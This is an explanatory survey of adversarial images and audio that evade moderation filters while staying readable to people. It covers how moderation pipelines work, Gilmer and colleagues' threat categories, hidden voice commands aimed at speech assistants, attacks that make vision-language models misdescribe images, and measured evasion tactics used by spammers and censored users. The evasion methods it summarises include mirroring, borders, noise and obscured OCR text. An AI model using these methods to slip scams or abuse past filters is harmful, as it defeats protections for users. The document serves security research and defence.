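# Adversarial images and audio that people can still read: perceptual limits on attackers and on filters

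## Filters, adversarial inputs and human audiences

Social networks, mail providers and chat services use automatic filters to decide whether an image, a recording or a text may reach other people. A filter may be a program that compares files with a list, a model that recognises nudity, or a speech recogniser (a system that turns speech into text) combined with a list of forbidden words. People who want to get something past a filter can often change their picture or recording a great deal, but somebody must still be able to read the caption, recognise the face or follow the speech. An advertiser, for example, gains nothing by evading a filter if customers cannot read the advertisement.

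Researchers in computer security, vision and speech have asked how much the need to keep a post understandable to people limits its sender, and whether filters that perceive more as people do could exploit that need. The answers to both questions depend on what happens to a post between its sender and its audience.

### From upload to audience

Suppose a fraudster posts a photograph of a famous investor with a caption across it promising to double any deposit, and sends the same promise as a voice message. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes the usual order of events on large services. The service first compares the picture with databases of known forbidden material and blocks it if it finds a match. Otherwise the picture goes up, typically within seconds. Shortly before or after that, classifiers estimate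 how likely it is to break a rule. If the estimate is high enough, the service may remove the picture automatically. If the picture is only suspicious, it joins a queue for a human moderator, and other users can often still see it while it waits. Users can also report it, which sends it to a moderator too. The moderator removes it or leaves it up, and the fraudster can normally appeal a removal.

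Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one set of models that makes predictions about a post and a separate system that decides whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. So a picture can get past a filter and still reach few people.

Checking a voice message takes more steps. *Audio Moderation*, a glossary entry from Stream, a company that sells moderation software, divides the work into finding the speech in a recording, transcribing it, and checking the transcript like any other text. Words that the speech recogniser misses never reach the text check. In Stream's own service, the result for a clip stays pending until transcription and classification have finished.

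Ofcom points out that human moderators commonly see only items that a classifier has flagged or someone has reported. A moderator therefore sees a picture that passes the classifier only if a viewer reports it, and an audience that wants the picture has little reason to do so. Moderators may also know less than the audience does. In The Markup's *How Automated Content Moderation Works Even When It Doesn't Work* (2024), Joshua Sklar, who used to moderate posts for Facebook, gave the example of a slur spelled out across a series of image posts, which a moderator looking at only one of them could not recognize.

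Automatic checks do most of the detecting. YouTube reported that automatic flagging was first to detect 93.7% of the videos it removed in early 2023, a figure that Ofcom cites. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) describes a gradual move to what the company calls AI-first enforcement, wherever newer models have consistently beaten its existing systems in tests. Each day, one of the new systems found 5,000 attempts to trick people into giving away their log-in details, none of which any review team had caught. People still make the final call on high-impact decisions, including appeals over disabled accounts.

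### What the filters examine

A service can match uploads against known items without analyzing what the picture shows. It computes a short code, called a hash, from each upload and looks it up in a list. An ordinary hash changes completely when the file changes slightly, so services also use perceptual hashes, which are partial fingerprints based on features that survive editing. The Markup reports that Facebook used hashes to block 80% of 1.5 million re-uploads of the video of the 2019 Christchurch mosque shooting. Hashes don't help with a picture that nobody has posted before.

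Choosing how loosely a filter should match images is hard. Meta gives the example of a false headline about public health, a screenshot of that headline with a menu bar above it, and a third image in which two changed words make the headline true. People can easily tell that the screenshot repeats the falsehood and the reworded version does not. A filter that matches strictly enough to allow the true headline may also allow the screenshot.

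For new material, services use image classifiers, which learn from labelled examples and score each picture against a fixed list of categories, such as nudity or graphic violence. A classifier may have no category for a fraudulent caption, so services also use optical character recognition (OCR) to extract text from the picture. Another program then checks the text against a list of blocked words or with a model that has learned from past moderation decisions. Northeastern University's *Content Moderation Techniques* describes these two approaches. Speech recognisers similarly convert speech in recordings to text.

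Real services combine these tools. Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This* (2018) found that WeChat, China's dominant chat application, ran both OCR and visual matching on pictures that users posted to their friends. A picture with sensitive text typically vanished from other people's feeds after 5 to 30 seconds. *(Can’t) Picture This 2* (2019) documented real-time filtering of chat images, with an index of hashes to speed it up.

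A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question together and answers in text. A service could ask one whether the investor picture is a scam, and the model could use both the face and the caption to answer. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* contrasts such a model with a classifier for traffic lights whose only possible answers are "stop" and "go". Because a vision-language model can give a wider range of answers, someone who controls the image may get a reply that the designers never planned for.

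### Inputs designed to cause mistakes

An adversarial input is one that somebody has designed to make a machine-learning system err. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses this broad definition for the term "adversarial example" and stresses that an input qualifies because an adversary supplied it, not because it has some special property. By this definition, the investor picture becomes an adversarial input as soon as the fraudster alters the lettering to confuse OCR, even if the alteration is crude.

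Many researchers use the term more narrowly, for a correctly classified picture plus a very small change. This usage dates from December 2013 and *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and chose a wrong label for each. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that would make the network label x + r as l, while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. They found such a change for every picture they tried. Over 64 pictures, the average change was about 0.0065, on a scale where a pixel's value runs from 0 to 1. The altered pictures printed in the paper look the same as the originals, but the network labelled them all as ostriches.

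A less famous result from the same paper is more relevant to readable messages. Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits with random noise until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. On adversarial digits, where the changes were far smaller, the targeted classifiers got none right. So classifiers can read some images that people can hardly read, and can misread images that people still read correctly. The weakness persists, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extends the theory of it to most networks of a standard design for image recognition.

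The practice predates the 2013 result. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on it to 2004, when computer scientists showed that a few careful changes to an email could get it past a simple spam filter while keeping it readable. Spammers soon began putting their text in attached images, where text filters could not detect it. *Trends in Combating Image Spam E-mails* (2012) repeats an estimate from the security company McAfee that emails with such images came to make up about 30% of all spam.

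### What the attacker knows

How hard a filter is to evade depends partly on what the attacker knows about it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its design and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system, but may be able to submit inputs and observe the results. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two. NIST acknowledges that the white-box assumption is very strong. Testers make it to find the worst case.

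Our fraudster is in the black-box position, but Biggio and Roli point out that such an attacker at least knows what task the filter performs, and so roughly what kind of data it was trained on. Mistakes can also carry over from one system to another. When Szegedy and colleagues took digits designed against one classifier and fed them to five others, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Attacks on an unknown system are therefore possible but unreliable. A platform can also hide its decisions. Citizen Lab found that WeChat keeps a censored picture visible to the person who posted it and doesn't notify them that others cannot see it.

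An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the input against it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume that the attacker has full access to the classifier and any defence around it, except for the random choices the defence makes while running. Suppose a service adds a program that cleans up noisy pictures before OCR. Testing the program on last year's noisy pictures measures only how it handles attackers who don't know about it, while those who do will look for pictures that still defeat OCR after the cleaning. Google's researchers write in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that tests with fixed attacks give a useful baseline but often fail to account for how a resourceful attacker will respond.

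The order in which evaders and defenders move matters for the same reason. Gilmer and colleagues observe that if evaders have to commit to a method first, the defender can collect samples of it and train a new model on them. A filter that has to work unchanged against every later method is in a much weaker position.

### Two conditions on one input

The payload is whatever must reach the human audience: the promise in the caption, the identity of a face, the words of a recording. An evader needs one input that meets two conditions at once:

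1. The person recovers the payload from it.
2. The filter lets it pass.

Let p be the payload, H(x) the message a person takes from an input x, and F(x) the filter's decision. The evader wants an x for which H(x) = p and F(x) = pass. People differ in what they take from an input, and a trick that works on one picture may fail on another, so researchers have to measure how many people get the message and how many inputs pass the filter.

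Either condition is easy to meet alone. Anyone can read a clean copy of the caption, and almost any filter will pass a blank square. Neither condition requires the image to resemble an original. In the 2013 experiments the change had to be as small as possible, but the fraudster can redraw everything as long as people can still read the promise. Other evaders have to stay closer to an original, or at least avoid looking odd, so the perceptual limit depends on the purpose.

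Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, tested whether people and moderation systems could recognise abusive messages whose visual layout carries meaning for a human reader. People recognised the abuse in over 86% of cases, while thirteen widely used moderation systems, some of them commercial, detected less than 1%. Those systems mainly process a text's characters and largely ignore its appearance, so the result does not show how well a filter that analyses the page as an image would do.

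The two conditions exclude a similar-looking problem that Gilmer and colleagues discuss, in which researchers have made recordings that voice assistants interpret as commands but people cannot understand at all. The message in these recordings is meant for the machine, and the attack would fail if people understood it.

### Who evades filters

People who evade filters are usually called attackers, and the word fits some of them better than others. It fits the makers of phishing pages, fake websites that trick people into giving away passwords. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector could not classify confidently, and found 100 adversarial ones. Their makers had used fairly simple image edits, not the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. A phishing page has to look right to its victim, much as an advertiser's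 spam has to make sense to a customer.

A pirate's audience is on the side of the person evading the filter. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match to viewers who will tolerate cropping and other obvious changes as long as they can enjoy the fight. A harasser who posts compromising pictures of someone needs onlookers to recognise the victim, but those onlookers are neither accomplices nor targets.

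Other people evade filters to avoid censorship. After the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017, Citizen Lab found that WeChat blocked pictures even in one-to-one chats, including a cartoon of an empty chair that symbolised Liu. The group also showed that a picture could look much like a forbidden one to a person and still pass the filter.

Surveillance gives people a similar motive. Photographers who document protests may want to publish pictures that viewers can understand but that face recognition software cannot use to identify the protesters. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) use this example to defend some evasion. They note that a face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a stronger defence against evasion works against both. They also warn that each round of evasion and repair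 may push a surveillance state towards more intrusive methods, such as identifying people by how they walk.

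## Why the message must stay readable to people

How much someone can alter a picture or recording depends on who has to accept the result. Gilmer and colleagues complained in 2018 that research on adversarial inputs had mostly ignored this. Nearly all the defence papers they surveyed, well over fifty, gave the attacker a randomly chosen picture and allowed only a small change, often because people were not supposed to notice it. They proposed a wider set of rules, based on attacks that someone might actually want to carry out.

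### Five constraints on an attacker

The scheme has five categories, based on whether the attacker has to start from a particular image or recording and how a person must perceive the result.

| Constraint | What the attacker starts from | What a person must find in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given original | No difference from the original |
| Content-preserving change | A given original | The same content, however altered |
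| Non-suspicious input | Anything | Something that looks or sounds genuine |
| Content-constrained input | Anything | A payload of the required kind |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Nothing in particular |

If the original is a photograph of a particular person, a content-preserving change can make it as ugly as the attacker likes, as long as it still clearly shows that person. A content-constrained attacker must also convey certain content but can choose the picture. For example, if any photograph of a cat is acceptable, the attacker can try a thousand of them.

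A fraudster who can choose among many pictures may not need to alter any of them. Suppose a filter misses 2% of scam pictures and a fraudster has 100 different ones. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through unaltered is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack", and it threatens any filter that makes mistakes on ordinary pictures. A service can make the attack harder by banning an account after its first forbidden upload, which limits how many pictures one sender can try.

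If nobody can tell an altered picture x from its original x₀, people take the same message from both, so H(x) = H(x₀). Every such change therefore preserves content, but many content-preserving changes are obvious. A filter that withstands all content-preserving changes also withstands the invisible ones, but one that withstands only invisible changes may still fail on obvious ones.

Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this on the best defence then available for a standard collection of handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it with the small changes it was built to resist. Gilmer's group altered only the background around each digit, which left the digit easy for people to read, and the classifier got every picture wrong. Drawing one random line across the picture also worked, after a median of six attempts, and required no knowledge of the model.

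### Accomplices, onlookers and guards

Which constraint applies depends largely on the people who will see or hear the result, and on what they want.

Someone pirating a boxing match has to start from that particular broadcast and alter it so that the copyright filter fails to recognize it. Gilmer and colleagues class this as a content-preserving attack, since the altered stream must still show the match. The viewers also want the stream to get past the filter, and the changes can be drastic. Some pirates point a camera at a television.

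A harasser who posts a compromising photograph also has to keep its content recognisable, but to a different audience, which Gilmer and colleagues call a neutral third party. Unlike a boxing fan, who may tolerate a bad picture for an hour, these onlookers have little reason to work at recognising the victim and probably won't study a smeared face. If they do recognise the victim, they may also recognise the abuse, and a visible disguise that defeats the filter doesn't stop them from reporting the photograph.

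In the voice-assistant case, the attacker hides a command to a household device, say to unlock a security system, in a voicemail or a television advertisement. The recording doesn't have to convey anything to the device's owner, but it has to sound innocuous so that the owner doesn't notice the attack. Gilmer and colleagues therefore treat it as a non-suspicious input. They acknowledge that this case assumes somebody is present and listening, and that the device obeys without confirming the command aloud. If nobody is in the room, the attacker can play any sound.

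Guards make the same difference to a camera system that looks for banned visitors. If guards are watching the entrance, the visitors can only wear a disguise that leaves the face mostly uncovered and looks like a real person, but without guards they can wear whatever defeats the camera.

Gilmer and colleagues classify email spam as a content-constrained attack, because a spammer can compose any message that delivers the advertisement. Fraud is harder to classify, because the victim of the fake investment offer has to believe the promise as well as read it. Lettering distorted enough to defeat OCR may put the victim off even if it is perfectly legible, so the fraudster needs an input that both carries the message and looks ordinary.

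Human moderators are guards too, though they may never see a picture that passes the classifier and pleases its viewers.

### Commands that people cannot understand

Some attackers want a message that people cannot understand. *Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya et al., 2015) showed that a machine could recognize speech in a recording that a person heard as noise. Phone assistants at the time did not distinguish their owners' voices from other people's, so a stranger nearby could have given a phone commands that its owner did not understand.

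In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) measured how well phones and people understood disguised voice commands. A speech recogniser reduces sound to a small set of features and discards the rest, including some of what people use to follow speech. The researchers tried to remove the parts that only people need, without knowing how the recogniser worked internally. They played the disguised commands to two smartphones over background noise and paid online workers to write down what they heard. The table gives the share of commands that the phones and workers understood.

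| Command | Phones, clear version | People, clear version | Phones, disguised version | People, disguised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 89% | 95% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 69% | 45% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 87% | 40% | 94% |

Disguising "OK Google" cut human understanding to a quarter of its former level, while the phones recognised the command as well as before. With "Call 911", people understood the disguised version far more often than the phones recognised it. The researchers had judged that recording unintelligible before the test, and they suggest that Americans may have been primed to recognise such a common phrase. Someone who disguises a caption for people to read may make the opposite mistake and overestimate how easily others can read it, because they already know what it says.

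An attacker with full knowledge of the recogniser did much better. Carlini and colleagues made a command that CMU Sphinx, an open-source system, recognised 82 times out of 100. Workers tried 377 times to transcribe such commands and captured the meaning only once, whereas they captured the meaning of ordinary speech 74% of the time. The workers could replay the recordings and earned a bonus for correct answers, so a bystander who heard a command once would presumably do worse.

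These recognisers dated from the mid-2010s, but other designs had the same weakness. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) attacked 12 models, seven of them proprietary, and succeeded against all 12 without using knowledge of their internals. They assumed that a victim might hear the sound but would be unable to decipher it.

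A sound that nobody understands can still attract attention. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) argues that although people may take hidden commands for noise, a thoughtful listener may become suspicious. When Carlini and colleagues placed a hidden command between two phrases of normal speech, only 24% of workers tried to transcribe it, so most apparently did not think it was speech. But the workers were doing a paid task at a computer and had no reason to wonder where a strange noise was coming from. According to Gilmer and colleagues, whether a person would find a brief burst of noise more suspicious than an almost normal recording depends on where the device is.

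A dissident on a monitored phone line needs the other person to understand the call while speech recognisers mishear it. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) developed attacks that have this effect.

### Does any attacker need an invisible change?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that an attacker could defeat only by making changes nobody could detect, and did not find a compelling one. Several papers they reviewed imagined an attacker subtly altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car would misread it, but the attacker could knock the sign over instead. Another imagined a cheque that a bank's machine would read as a larger sum. A bank teller who looked at the image would see that the amount did not match, so a traditional forgery might work better.

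The group accepts that discreet changes are useful. They are easier for an attacker to deny and may be usable for longer before anyone detects them. But if no invisible change works, the attacker can try a visible one or start from another picture, so a defence that stops only invisible changes leaves both options open.

Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2019), in *AdVersarial*, replied that ad-blocking is a perfect example of the supposedly missing case. They studied ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance, much as a person would. Such a blocker runs on the user's own computer, so a publisher or advertising network can download a copy and study it. The network has to get a particular advertisement past the blocker, so it cannot keep trying others until one passes. It also wants to avoid disturbing the user's experience of the page. Regulations require advertisements to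 be clearly recognisable, which limits how much anyone can alter a label such as "Sponsored". In the paper's experiments, changes that people would not notice almost always defeated every visual detector tested.

Facebook's behaviour supports part of this argument. Tramèr and colleagues report that the company kept changing the code behind its "Sponsored" label to confuse ad-blockers, without changing what users saw.

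A publisher trying to evade ad blockers may not need its changes to be indistinguishable. An indistinguishable change is one that people cannot detect by comparing the result with the original, and someone reading a news site never sees the original advertisement. A slightly grainy version would probably serve the ad network nearly as well if it still looked like a normal advertisement, which is only the weaker, non-suspicious constraint. The advertiser, however, can compare the two versions and may insist on a faithful copy. Ad blocking is therefore a better example of attackers strongly preferring invisible changes than of attackers needing them.

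### What spammers and illicit advertisers do

People who send spam or post forbidden advertisements rarely have clients who demand perfect images, and their past behavior suggests that they accept a lot of visible damage.

Image spam dates from 2005. After spammers sent large amounts of it in 2006 and 2007, defenders responded with lists of known spam images and with OCR, as Biggio and Roli recount. *A survey and experimental evaluation of image spam filtering techniques* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2011) describes how spammers got around both. Spammers varied the images at random so that new copies would not match the lists, and they obscured the lettering so that OCR could not read it. The results looked rather like CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, partly to stop spam.

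Readers could easily see the specks and smears, and a filter designed to detect them could find them too. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2007), in *Image Spam Filtering by Content Obscuring Detection*, proposed detecting the obscuring itself, which they considered a main characteristic of most image spam. So a visible disguise can reveal an attempt at evasion even if the audience doesn't mind it. Other researchers later trained classifiers on simple visual features. The volume of image spam eventually fell, though not necessarily because of these filters.

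Much more detailed figures are available for disguised pornographic pictures that advertise apps, websites and other products. For *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues collected 4,042,698 images from two Chinese social networks, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, between March and August 2018. They wrote software to find pornographic pictures that carried promotional text or a QR code and had escaped at least one of four widely available detectors. It found 4,353. In a test on 500 pictures that the researchers had labelled by hand, 91% of the software's flags were correct, and it found 85% of the pictures it should have flagged.

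The disguises were mostly conspicuous. Of the 4,353 pictures, 48.9% had added noise, 34.8% were partly covered, 24.9% were at an unusual angle and 19.0% were blurred. Colour changes (3.7%) and added textures (3.0%) were rare. At least three kinds of disguise appeared together in 816 pictures.

The best of the four detectors caught 39.7% of the pictures, and 35.6% got past all four. These figures probably understate how well the detectors worked against disguised pornography in general, because the collection leaves out every picture that all four caught.

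Yuan and colleagues also searched the collection for pictures that had passed all four detectors with almost invisible changes, and found none. To check that their software was not overlooking such pictures, they made 200 with a published method. All 200 fooled Yahoo's detector, and their software found 196. The advertisers seem to have relied on ordinary image edits. In the study that NIST describes, the makers of phishing pages did much the same.

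Still, the advertisers had to keep the pictures sexually appealing and give customers some way to get in touch. The software built by Yuan and colleagues is an early example of a filter that makes use of what an evader has to leave intact. It first looks for text or a QR code, then finds each person in the picture and examines that part separately, which reduces the effect of noise elsewhere. An advertiser could defeat it by obscuring the whole picture, but would risk losing customers' interest. The researchers concede that someone who knew the design could also evade it in other ways, such as by attacking the component that finds people.

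The advertisers could disguise somewhat more of their message by relying on what customers knew and the apps they had. Some advertisements called the chat service QQ "penguin", after the animal in its logo, which a reader would understand but a simple word list might not contain. The pictures also contained 1,430 QR codes. A common open-source scanner could not read 595 of them, but WeChat's scanner could, and many of the intended customers had WeChat on their phones.

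All these pictures come from Chinese services, where strict censorship gives advertisers a strong reason to disguise pornography. In a smaller check of popular Twitter posts, the group found only six such pictures among 80,000. The percentages may not apply elsewhere, but advertisers elsewhere should have the same reason to accept visible changes, since a customer who wants the product has little reason to object to a noisy picture.

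### Known pictures and new messages

Many of the disguised advertisements were variations on older ones. In the largest campaign Yuan and colleagues found, 1,238 of 1,325 pictures came from a single image. A service can try to catch such a picture by recognising the original image or by detecting pornography in the picture itself.

A filter that only recognises known items is easier to evade. Evaders need to make the picture different enough from the stored copy that it no longer matches, since the filter does not analyse what the picture shows. When a filter reads captions or identifies objects, evaders have to stop it from recognising the payload while people still can.

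WeChat used both kinds of filter. In *An analysis of automatic image filtering on WeChat Moments*, Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata (2018) tested 15 political images that the service blocked, and all 15 got through when mirrored. Other changes of shape worked on most but not all of the images they tried. People can still recognise Liu Xiaobo in a mirrored drawing, so the researchers concluded that this filter compared uploads with a blacklist of particular pictures and did not recognise their subjects. They point out that a blacklist lets a censor block a picture on any topic as soon as it starts to spread.

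Each change makes the picture worse for viewers in a different way. Mirroring reverses any writing in the picture. Blurring soon defeated the filter, but it also destroys the edges that people use to recognise things. A black border leaves the picture itself intact, so viewers only have to put up with the border.

Knockel and colleagues also tested WeChat's OCR filter, which looks for forbidden phrases in images. They found two ways of drawing these phrases that they considered easy to read but that the filter usually missed. One method evaded the filter in all 150 tests. However, the researchers judged the legibility themselves, and the "Call 911" experiment shows that such judgements can be wrong.

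They suspect that WeChat's blacklist used perceptual hashing, but could not confirm it. A perceptual hash turns a picture into a short string of bits, and similar pictures get similar strings. The service counts the positions where two strings differ and declares a match if the count is below a threshold. Yuan and colleagues, for example, used 128-bit strings, for which two completely different pictures typically differ at about 64 positions.

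Tramèr and colleagues tested a perceptual hash on images from ten news websites, including 41 copies of a logo that marks advertisements. The logo exists in many slightly different versions, and exact matching missed 33 of the copies. The perceptual hash missed only three and wrongly matched three of 824 other images. But when the researchers deliberately altered logos to escape the hash, in ways that people would hardly notice, they succeeded every time. The hash was especially simple and the images were small, so the large platforms' hashes may do better.

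A service can also add altered copies of a picture to its blacklist. Knockel and colleagues tested the famous photograph of a man standing in front of tanks during the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. WeChat still blocked it after they added a kind of border that got most similarly shaped pictures past the filter. Many copies with such borders were already circulating on the internet, and the researchers think some of them may have been on the blacklist.

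Citizen Lab found that WeChat looks up each image file sent in a private or group chat in its index of exact hashes. If the file isn't there, WeChat delivers the image and queues it for analysis, so the first recipient can see a forbidden picture even if WeChat blocks every later copy. One delivery may be enough for someone writing to a friend, but an advertiser who hopes to reach thousands of customers has to keep producing new versions.

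## Measuring what people notice and understand

Knockel and colleagues judged for themselves which of their disguised phrases were easy to read. Researchers who study small changes to pictures often don't ask anyone else either. They calculate a distance between the altered picture and the original, and assume that people won't notice the change if the distance is small. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers on adversarial inputs and found that 27 relied on such distances. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and in a fifth, the researchers assumed without giving evidence that the distances match human perception well.

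### Distances between pixels

A computer stores a grey picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel, which here run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Suppose an attacker changes the n numbers by d₁, d₂, …, dₙ. The two most common measures of the overall change are:

L2 = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

L∞ = the largest of |d₁|, |d₂|, …, |dₙ|

L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to n dimensions. L∞, or L-infinity, is the largest change to any single pixel. Some researchers also use L0, the number of pixels that change. A perceptual budget is the largest change a study allows under its chosen measure, such as an L∞ of 0.1.

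L2 can be a misleading measure of whether a change affects what people read. In a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit, drawn in white on black, raising all 784 pixels by 0.2 (assuming that none is already above 0.8) gives an L2 change of √(784 × 0.2²) = 5.6. The background turns dark grey, but people can still read the digit. If the digit is a 1, switching eight pixels beside its top from black to white gives an L2 change of only √8, or about 2.8, but may turn it into a 7 if the pixels form a bar. An L2 budget of 3 would therefore allow the second change but not the first.

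The same thing happens with real handwriting. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, found a 7 and a 9 in a standard collection of digits that are only 3.21 apart in L2 distance. L∞ does better on the example above, where it is 0.2 for the brightening and 1 for the new bar, but it fails in other cases.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argued in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small Lp distance between two pictures is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike. It isn't necessary because a slight shift or rotation changes nearly every pixel. In two small colour photographs altered this way, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 stored numbers changed, but the pictures still looked much the same.

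To show that a short distance isn't sufficient either, the group recruited 399 people to give small images one of ten labels. Some saw the originals. Others saw images altered to fool a classifier, or altered by a similar distance to fool people as well. The table gives the share of correct labels.

| Measure and images | Originals | Altered to fool a classifier | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
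| L0, digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the digits in the last column, a team member edited each image by hand, changing 4.5% of the pixels on average. People were confident in their answers but scored 3%, while blind guessing would have scored about 10%, so they usually saw a different digit.

The result may be weaker for larger pictures, because all the images were thumbnails, in which a few pixels can carry a lot of meaning. Sharif and colleagues also stress that they don't claim earlier attacks were visible. An attack that stays within one of these budgets can be invisible, but the budget doesn't guarantee it.

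People usually notice a change to a picture well before it alters what they think the picture shows. Sen and colleagues measured when people first notice a change, a threshold called the just-noticeable difference. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step and stopped when the picture first looked different from the original. Of 68 participants, 42 passed all the attention checks. If a distance metric matched human perception, all just-noticeable changes to the same picture would be equally large under that metric, at least for a typical viewer.

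The researchers changed the red values of 288 pixels in a photograph of a cat. The median participant noticed the change at a strength of 37, on a scale where colours run from 0 to 255, when the pixels were around the eyes, and at 62 when they were scattered at random. L0, L2, L∞ and the other Lp norms don't depend on where the changed pixels are, so none of them can distinguish these two changes at equal strength.

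### Structural similarity and learned distances

Structural similarity, or SSIM, was introduced in 2004 to measure how much quality a picture loses, for example through compression. It compares two pictures patch by patch, checking how closely their average brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark match. Identical pictures score 1.

SSIM is very sensitive to small movements. Sharif and colleagues report a score of only 0.36 for a photograph of a horse and a slightly shifted or rotated copy. But two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, higher than the 0.77 for one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it.

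A more recent measure, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), passes both pictures through a neural network trained on images and compares the features it computes, instead of the raw pixels. *R-LPIPS* (2023) describes the large collection of human judgments that researchers use to test such measures, in which people compared pairs of image patches.

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so adversarial inputs can fool it too. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) showed that changes too small for people to see can reverse a learned measure's ranking of which pictures are more alike. Someone could use such changes to upload a copyrighted picture without a service's matching program detecting it. So a measure that agrees well with people on ordinary pictures may not agree with them on pictures altered to attack it.

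Sen and colleagues found that neither SSIM nor a distance between network features (though not LPIPS itself) fitted their participants' responses better than pixel distances did. The L3 distance, which uses cubes and a cube root where L2 uses squares and a square root, fitted best, but even that varied a lot between kinds of change. The experiment covered only three photographs, all of animals.

### Noticing, judging quality and recovering the message

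Papers use words like "similar" and "imperceptible" to mean several different things. Sen and colleagues measured whether people notice a change. SSIM is meant to estimate how much worse a picture looks. The labelling test by Sharif and colleagues measured whether people can still identify the content.

These can vary independently. Anyone who compares the brightened digit with the original will notice the change and may find it ugly, but can still read the digit. If someone neatly removes the word "not" from a caption, the picture looks as good as before and readers have no reason to suspect a change, but they get the opposite message.

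An evader's first condition, H(x) = p, requires only that people can recover the message. Whether they notice the alteration also matters if the result must be indistinguishable from an original or must not look suspicious. Quality matters when the audience could go elsewhere, as viewers of a pirated boxing match could.

The reading gap is the share of messages that people get right minus the share that a machine gets right on the same inputs. For Carlini and colleagues' disguised "Call 911" command, people got 94% right and the machine got 40%, a gap of 54 percentage points. For "OK Google", people got 22% and the machine got 95%, a gap of −73 points. Such a gap suits someone hiding a command from people but would be useless for getting a message to them.

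### Scores for speech

Pixel-style distances work badly for sound, too. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, note that people may clearly hear a change that is small by such a measure, while a larger one may disappear beneath the speech because it stays below the masking threshold, the level under which other sounds drown it out. They use the signal-to-noise ratio instead, which they calculate in decibels (dB):

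SNR = 10 × log₁₀(energy of the speech ÷ energy of the added sound)

At their limit of 20 dB, the speech has 100 times as much energy as the added sound, but listeners may still hear it. In *SceneGuard*, Sang and Liu (2025) add noise at 10 to 20 dB and describe it as deliberately audible.

Speech engineers use separate scores for intelligibility and quality. Short-time objective intelligibility (STOI) compares an altered recording with the clean one over short stretches, and runs from 0 to 1. Sang and Liu treat anything above 0.85 as highly intelligible. Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ) runs from −0.5 to 4.5, and a score above 3 counts as good. Software computes both scores to predict how people would respond. In a listening test, people typically rate each recording's quality from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and researchers average the ratings.

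Sang and Liu's program SceneGuard makes a person's voice harder to clone from a recording by mixing in background noise that suits the setting, such as airport noise for someone speaking in an airport. The protected recordings scored 0.986 for intelligibility but only 2.03 for quality. By these scores, noise can make speech unpleasant without making it hard to follow, so a speaker whose audience only needs the words can accept a large loss of quality.

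Sang and Liu report no test with listeners. They describe their STOI score as "98.6% speech intelligibility", but STOI does not measure the share of words that people understand. Their other evidence is that a speech recogniser got 3.6% of the words wrong. That is reasonable support for a program meant to disguise a voice and leave the words clear. A recogniser's error rate would not help in judging a recording designed to mislead recognisers, because a high rate would mean the attack had worked and would not show whether people could understand the words.

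### Asking people

The most direct way to test whether people notice a change is to mix altered and untouched items and ask them which are which. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* on M-Attack-V2, which alters pictures so that vision-language models describe something else. With a budget of 16, meaning each colour value can change by up to 16 steps out of 255, the attack succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model, 60% of the time.

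Participants marked each of 50 pictures, half of them altered, as "perturbed" or "clean". They correctly marked 42% of the altered pictures at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8.

The changes that participants missed may still have been detectable. Participants wrongly flagged only 2% of the clean pictures in the first case and 6.9% in the second. If they had been unable to tell clean pictures from altered ones, they would have flagged both equally often. They could evidently see something at either budget, but seem to have answered "clean" when they were unsure. More suspicious participants might have caught more of the altered pictures, but with more false alarms.

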